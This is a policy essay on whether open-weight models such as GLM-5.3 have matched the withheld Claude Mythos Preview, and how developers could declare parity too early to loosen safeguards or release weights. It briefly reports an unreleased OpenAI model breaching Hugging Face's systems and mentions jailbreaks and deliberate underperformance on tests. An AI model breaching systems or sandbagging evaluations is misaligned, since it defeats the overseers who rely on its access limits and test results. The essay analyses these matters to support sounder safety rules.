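Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures" and that little had changed in the month or more since its release. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) dates his article to 6 October. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents and thought a leak would be bad for society, but he saw this as an acceleration of existing risk instead of a sudden jump.

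Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, responds to some strong predictions, including one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Claude Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. If the open-weight GLM-5.3 is nearly as good, its release has partly tested that prediction.

However, the test lasted only about six weeks, from the release of the weights to Lambert's first article. If serious attacks happen at a steady average rate and the public learns of every one, seeing none in six weeks is compatible with an average of up to three in that time, or about 26 a year. In reality, victims may take months to discover an attack, and they often can't tell which model the attacker used.

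By the release in August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. With the same model in April, attackers would have faced software with more of those flaws unfixed. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights at the start. It may even be evidence that the delay helped, although nobody has measured how many of the flaws were fixed in time or would have mattered to attackers.

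Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone using Epoch's Firefox result would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page.

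The October disclosures don't refute his original argument. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and a disclosure isn't an attack. Linking the wave to GLM-5.3 would take evidence that attackers had used that model.

The amount of harm GLM-5.3 causes also doesn't show whether it has matched Mythos Preview. Little harm could mean that GLM-5.3 fell well short, or that the two models are equal and turning an exploit into serious damage is harder than people feared. Widespread harm wouldn't establish parity either, since a model with three-quarters of Mythos Preview's success rate could cause plenty.

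Lambert's evidence bears instead on how much the decision matters. In the marginal-risk formula, parity makes the difference between *R*(*E* + *m*) and *R*(*E*) small because attackers already have a substitute for *m*. The difference would also be small if models of this class turned out to cause little harm, and a developer might then be justified in releasing the weights before any open model had fully caught up. The developer would need a much longer record than six weeks, covering attacks as well as disclosures, and would have to judge each of the model's other dangerous skills separately.

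## Why developers have reason to declare parity early

The evidence on GLM-5.3 can support or refute a claim of parity with Claude Mythos Preview, depending on the rule used to define parity. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the evidence is in effect choosing the answer. A developer that has been withholding a model often gains by saying that open models have caught up.

### What a withholding developer gains

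A withheld model earns less than it could because only a few approved customers can use it. Once an open-weight competitor appears, some of those customers can switch to it and run it themselves. Publishing the weights brings in no fees directly, but it attracts programmers who build on the model and may later pay for the developer's other products.

Declaring parity early also improves the developer's reputation. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed companies controlling them. A developer that opens its own model soon afterward looks generous, while one that keeps it closed may seem to be protecting its market.

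Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that comes on top of the cost of running a model, dropping the monitoring would cut the total by about a sixth. A competitor's release wouldn't justify dropping all of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI changed its practices partly because one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. A competitor's open release wouldn't prevent a repeat. But a developer that publishes weights can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines, so it avoids that expense.

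The developer also bears only part of the harm from a wrong release. Suppose, as in the section on writing the rule, that a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, so publishing requires a 95% probability of parity. If the developer suffers only 5% of the harm from a wrong release, through lawsuits and lost trust, but bears the full cost of a delay in lost business, the two are equally bad for it, and a 50% probability is enough. These shares are invented, but any developer that bears a larger share of the harm from delay than from a wrong release will accept weaker evidence than the public should.

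A company that depends on revenue from hosted access has a reason not to open its weights. Publishing a model gives its customers a free alternative and lets other hosting companies undercut it. The company gains more by declaring parity to loosen the safeguards on a hosted model, because it keeps the revenue. Companies that already use open releases to win users are more likely to declare parity early to justify releasing weights.

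### How true statements can mislead

A developer can announce parity too soon without lying. If its promise doesn't name a benchmark, it can pick an easy one. In July 2026 Anthropic could have said, correctly, that GLM-5.2 was within half a point of Mythos Preview on average across four science and mathematics tests. It could have left out ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 was far behind. Even on a better test, a wide margin can allow a premature announcement, as a ten-point margin would on complete V8 exploits.

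Comparing an open-weight model with a weak version of the withheld model can make a clear gap statistically insignificant. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it three times in ten. If the two were equally good, four total successes would split at least this favorably to Mythos Preview about 29% of the time. The newer checkpoint completed the range six times in ten, and equally good models would produce a gap at least that favorable to Mythos Preview only about 3% of the time, given seven total successes. A developer could therefore truthfully say that Kimi K3 was "not significantly worse" than Mythos Preview if it used the earlier checkpoint.

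A developer withholding a model can also point to competing systems that nobody can download. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos, though Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI said its Fugu Ultra "stands shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks. The developer could quote both claims accurately, but neither shows that a single downloadable model has reached that level, because both systems coordinate several models or agents.

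Having several reasonable tests to choose from brings the announcement forward even if every test is fair. Published lags run from about two to ten months. Suppose that each test would first show parity at a random time in that range. A test chosen in advance would show it after six months on average. If the developer can announce parity as soon as any one of *n* independent tests shows it, the average wait is

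2 + 8 / (*n* + 1) months,

or about 3.3 months with five tests. OpenAI had this kind of freedom in 2019, when it judged the full GPT-2 close enough to the public version after seeing the survey scores.

### What the safety frameworks permit

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they reserve the right to take competitors into account. For example, a company might lower its own protections after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

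OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, covers the case where another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

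The clause doesn't explain what rigorous confirmation involves. When OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous skills, the framework calls for a version that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The clause sets no such standard for a competitor's model and specifies no margin. It also covers systems a competitor has developed but not released, whereas OpenAI's shorter public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only releases.

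A hosted service can easily stay more protective than an open-weight competitor. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none. Almost any working filter offers more protection than that. But closed models' safeguards also fail. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI would therefore have to test its safeguards as well as list them.

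The same condition should stop OpenAI from using the clause to publish a withheld model's weights. The clause requires OpenAI's model to be better protected than the competitor's, but users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so OpenAI's would soon be about as unprotected.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the framework on 1 September, naming Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability.

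Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows the company to justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably pose.

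If Anthropic relies on that argument when risk across the industry is high, it must report how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve these reports, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

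This is a stronger check on the decision than OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stay more protective than a careless competitor. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. That is a fair reading of the policy, although the extra approval makes such a release harder.

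One of Anthropic's remaining commitments gives it a direct reason to conclude that competitors are close. If it clearly leads in developing a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it has committed to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't define a significant lead, and Anthropic's own belief that it no longer has one can end the obligation.

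*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework's April 2026 version, finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Meta defended opening its Code World Model partly by comparing the model's performance with that of similar open models.

GovAI doubts that companies always have enough information for these comparisons, because they would have to assess a competitor's model and verify that its protections are weaker. This is a serious problem when the competitor's model is closed. But anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a developer that claims parity with one has little excuse for not publishing a direct comparison.

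### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer may release a model up to 5% better than the best open one. The new model then becomes the best open model, and the next developer may go 5% beyond it. After ten releases, the level has risen to

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

times where it started. That is an increase of 63%, though each developer could say it had added only 5%. After 15 releases the level has more than doubled. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound in this way even if each release looks acceptable. A score that rises by 63% need not mean 63% more harm, though. Harm could rise less if attackers lack equipment or money, or much more if models pass the point at which novices start to succeed.

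A parity rule with a margin can have the same effect, because the margin sets how far ahead the withheld model may be when its developer publishes it. With a ten-point margin, a developer could publish a model that solves 60% of tasks when the best open model solves just over 50%. The best open model would then solve 60%, and another developer could publish one that solves almost 70%.

Developers often reply that refusing to release changes little when others release anyway. This is true of a single developer. If one of the ten holds back and the other nine carry on, the level rises by 55% instead of 63%, so it ends up less than 5% lower than it would have been. But together the ten cause the whole increase, so if they all hold back, the level doesn't rise at all.

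Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument in its policy. If one company paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The argument is much weaker as a reason to publish weights, because a company that withholds its weights can still train new models, sell hosted access and study safety.

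Withholding a model doesn't take away skills that open models already have. As Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media, "gating the frontier doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere". Withholding can still keep attackers from getting skills that open models lack, and in the same interview Dennison said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

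### Other parties' interests

Open developers gain attention by advertising a match with a famous restricted model. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had neared Mythos 5 at identifying software flaws, citing its CyberGym score. It also published results in which GLM-5.3 trailed. In Z.ai's timed exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for the model that Baptista and Chen identify as Mythos 5. With six hours, the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 fell from 58% of the closed model's total to 53%. Anyone who saw only the CyberGym comparison would have missed this gap.

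An open-weight developer may also want to play down its model's hacking skill, since regulators could try to block a dangerous release. Z.ai has not always done so. The risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI recommends that open-weight developers set more cautious triggers for testing than closed developers do, because open-weight developers lose central control of a model once it is released (Tse and colleagues). That advice could delay Z.ai's own releases, so it is more credible than a claim that helps sell the model.

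Security companies also have products to sell. Semgrep published its test of GLM-5.2 under the title "We have Mythos at home", although the test compared the model with Claude Opus, not Mythos. It covered the same kind of web flaw as Semgrep's August comparison with Mythos. Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a simple prompt, while the best Claude Opus model scored 37% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth of what the leading closed models cost.

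Semgrep cautioned that this was one run, on one dataset, with one class of flaw, and that it didn't prove open models had caught up more broadly. The caution was justified. GLM-5.2's results in the August test give an F1 of only

2 × 0.160 × 0.826 / (0.160 + 0.826) = 27%.

GLM-5.2's weights were the same, so the fall from 39% must come from differences in the test or from chance. The fall is six times as large as the lead over Opus.

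Semgrep's own software got the highest scores in the first test, 61% with GPT-5.5 and 53% with Opus 4.8. The finding that good software matters more than the choice of model therefore suits Semgrep's business. It may still be correct, and AISLE's experiments suggest the same, but AISLE sells a similar product.

Governments can benefit from a finding that open models have caught up or that they haven't. The United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, according to SC Media, and such controls are easier to defend if foreign developers have no equivalent. Sakana AI used the controls as a selling point, advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". China's government has an interest in a finding of parity, because Xi Jinping has backed open weights and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

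In May, CAISI, a U.S. agency, estimated a lag twice as long as Epoch AI did. The difference is weak evidence of bias, because the two organizations measured the lag from different dates, and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2's hacking skill agreed with those of its British counterpart.

Closed developers may gain from exaggerating either the danger of open models or their own lead. Overstating the danger may win them rules that burden their competitors. The Next Web notes that Anthropic once focused on theft of intellectual property but now names safety as its main worry about open weights. Developers can also charge more and reassure investors if they overstate their lead. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that the most advanced hacking skills are "unlikely to remain concentrated within a small number of leading American labs" for long, and calls for wider access to defensive tools, which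 it offers. The prediction has held up well so far, since government testers have confirmed that open models' hacking skills are improving quickly.

Anthropic's September finding that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived could support either stricter rules for open models or opening Mythos Preview. Because the same result can serve opposite purposes, who published it is a poor guide to whether it overstates or understates the gap. Readers learn more by checking which choices the publisher could still make after seeing the scores.

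### Making early declarations harder

A parity rule can remove most of those choices if the developer fixes the tests and margins before a competitor's model appears. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests to decide whether its own models were dangerous, saying that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A parity rule can let the developer update the tests if each change applies only to models announced after it. The developer then can't pick an easier test for a competitor's model it has already seen, or a harder one to keep its own weights closed.

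The developer could still rewrite the whole rule. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and one of them dropped the company's promise to pause. A one-year notice period, which is longer than any of the published lags, would make it harder for the developer to time changes to suit a model that is about to arrive.

Hidden questions keep open developers from training for the test. The withholding developer shouldn't see them either, because it could train its own model to do badly on them. The tester can post a hash of the questions in advance, just as the developer does with its weights, and later let auditors check that nobody replaced the questions. But outsiders can't tell whether hidden questions are too easy, so the tester should also publish the scores of several older models.

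The rule should also require a public record of every test, including those that open models failed, because readers need to know about the failures to judge how strongly a pass supports parity. If an open model falls short by exactly the margin and the developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. A pass on a single planned test can multiply the odds of parity by 16, but if readers know only that at least one of 20 tests was a pass, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.6.

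The record should also include every score for the withheld model. If different prompts or tools gave different results, the tester should use the setup in which the withheld model did best, since its developer gains from a low score. An outside tester should run the final comparison, because the developer could otherwise leave results out of the record.

None of these measures stops small steps from adding up. To prevent that, the rule needs a reference level that stays fixed as new models come out. Anthropic's policy has one for new biological and chemical weapons. The test is whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, and the suggested comparison is an imagined world with "only the best AI models as of 2023." Newer open models can't make a model look less dangerous by that standard.

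A parity rule still has to use current open models, because the marginal-risk argument depends on what attackers already have. It could add a cap, such as 20% above the best open model on the day the developer adopts the rule. If each release goes 5% beyond the last, the fourth would be the first to exceed the cap. Less careful developers may push open models past the cap anyway, and withholding an equally capable model would then protect few people. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger a new assessment of total risk instead of a permanent ban. People other than the executives who want the release should have to approve it, as Anthropic already requires when marginal risk plays a major role in its decision.
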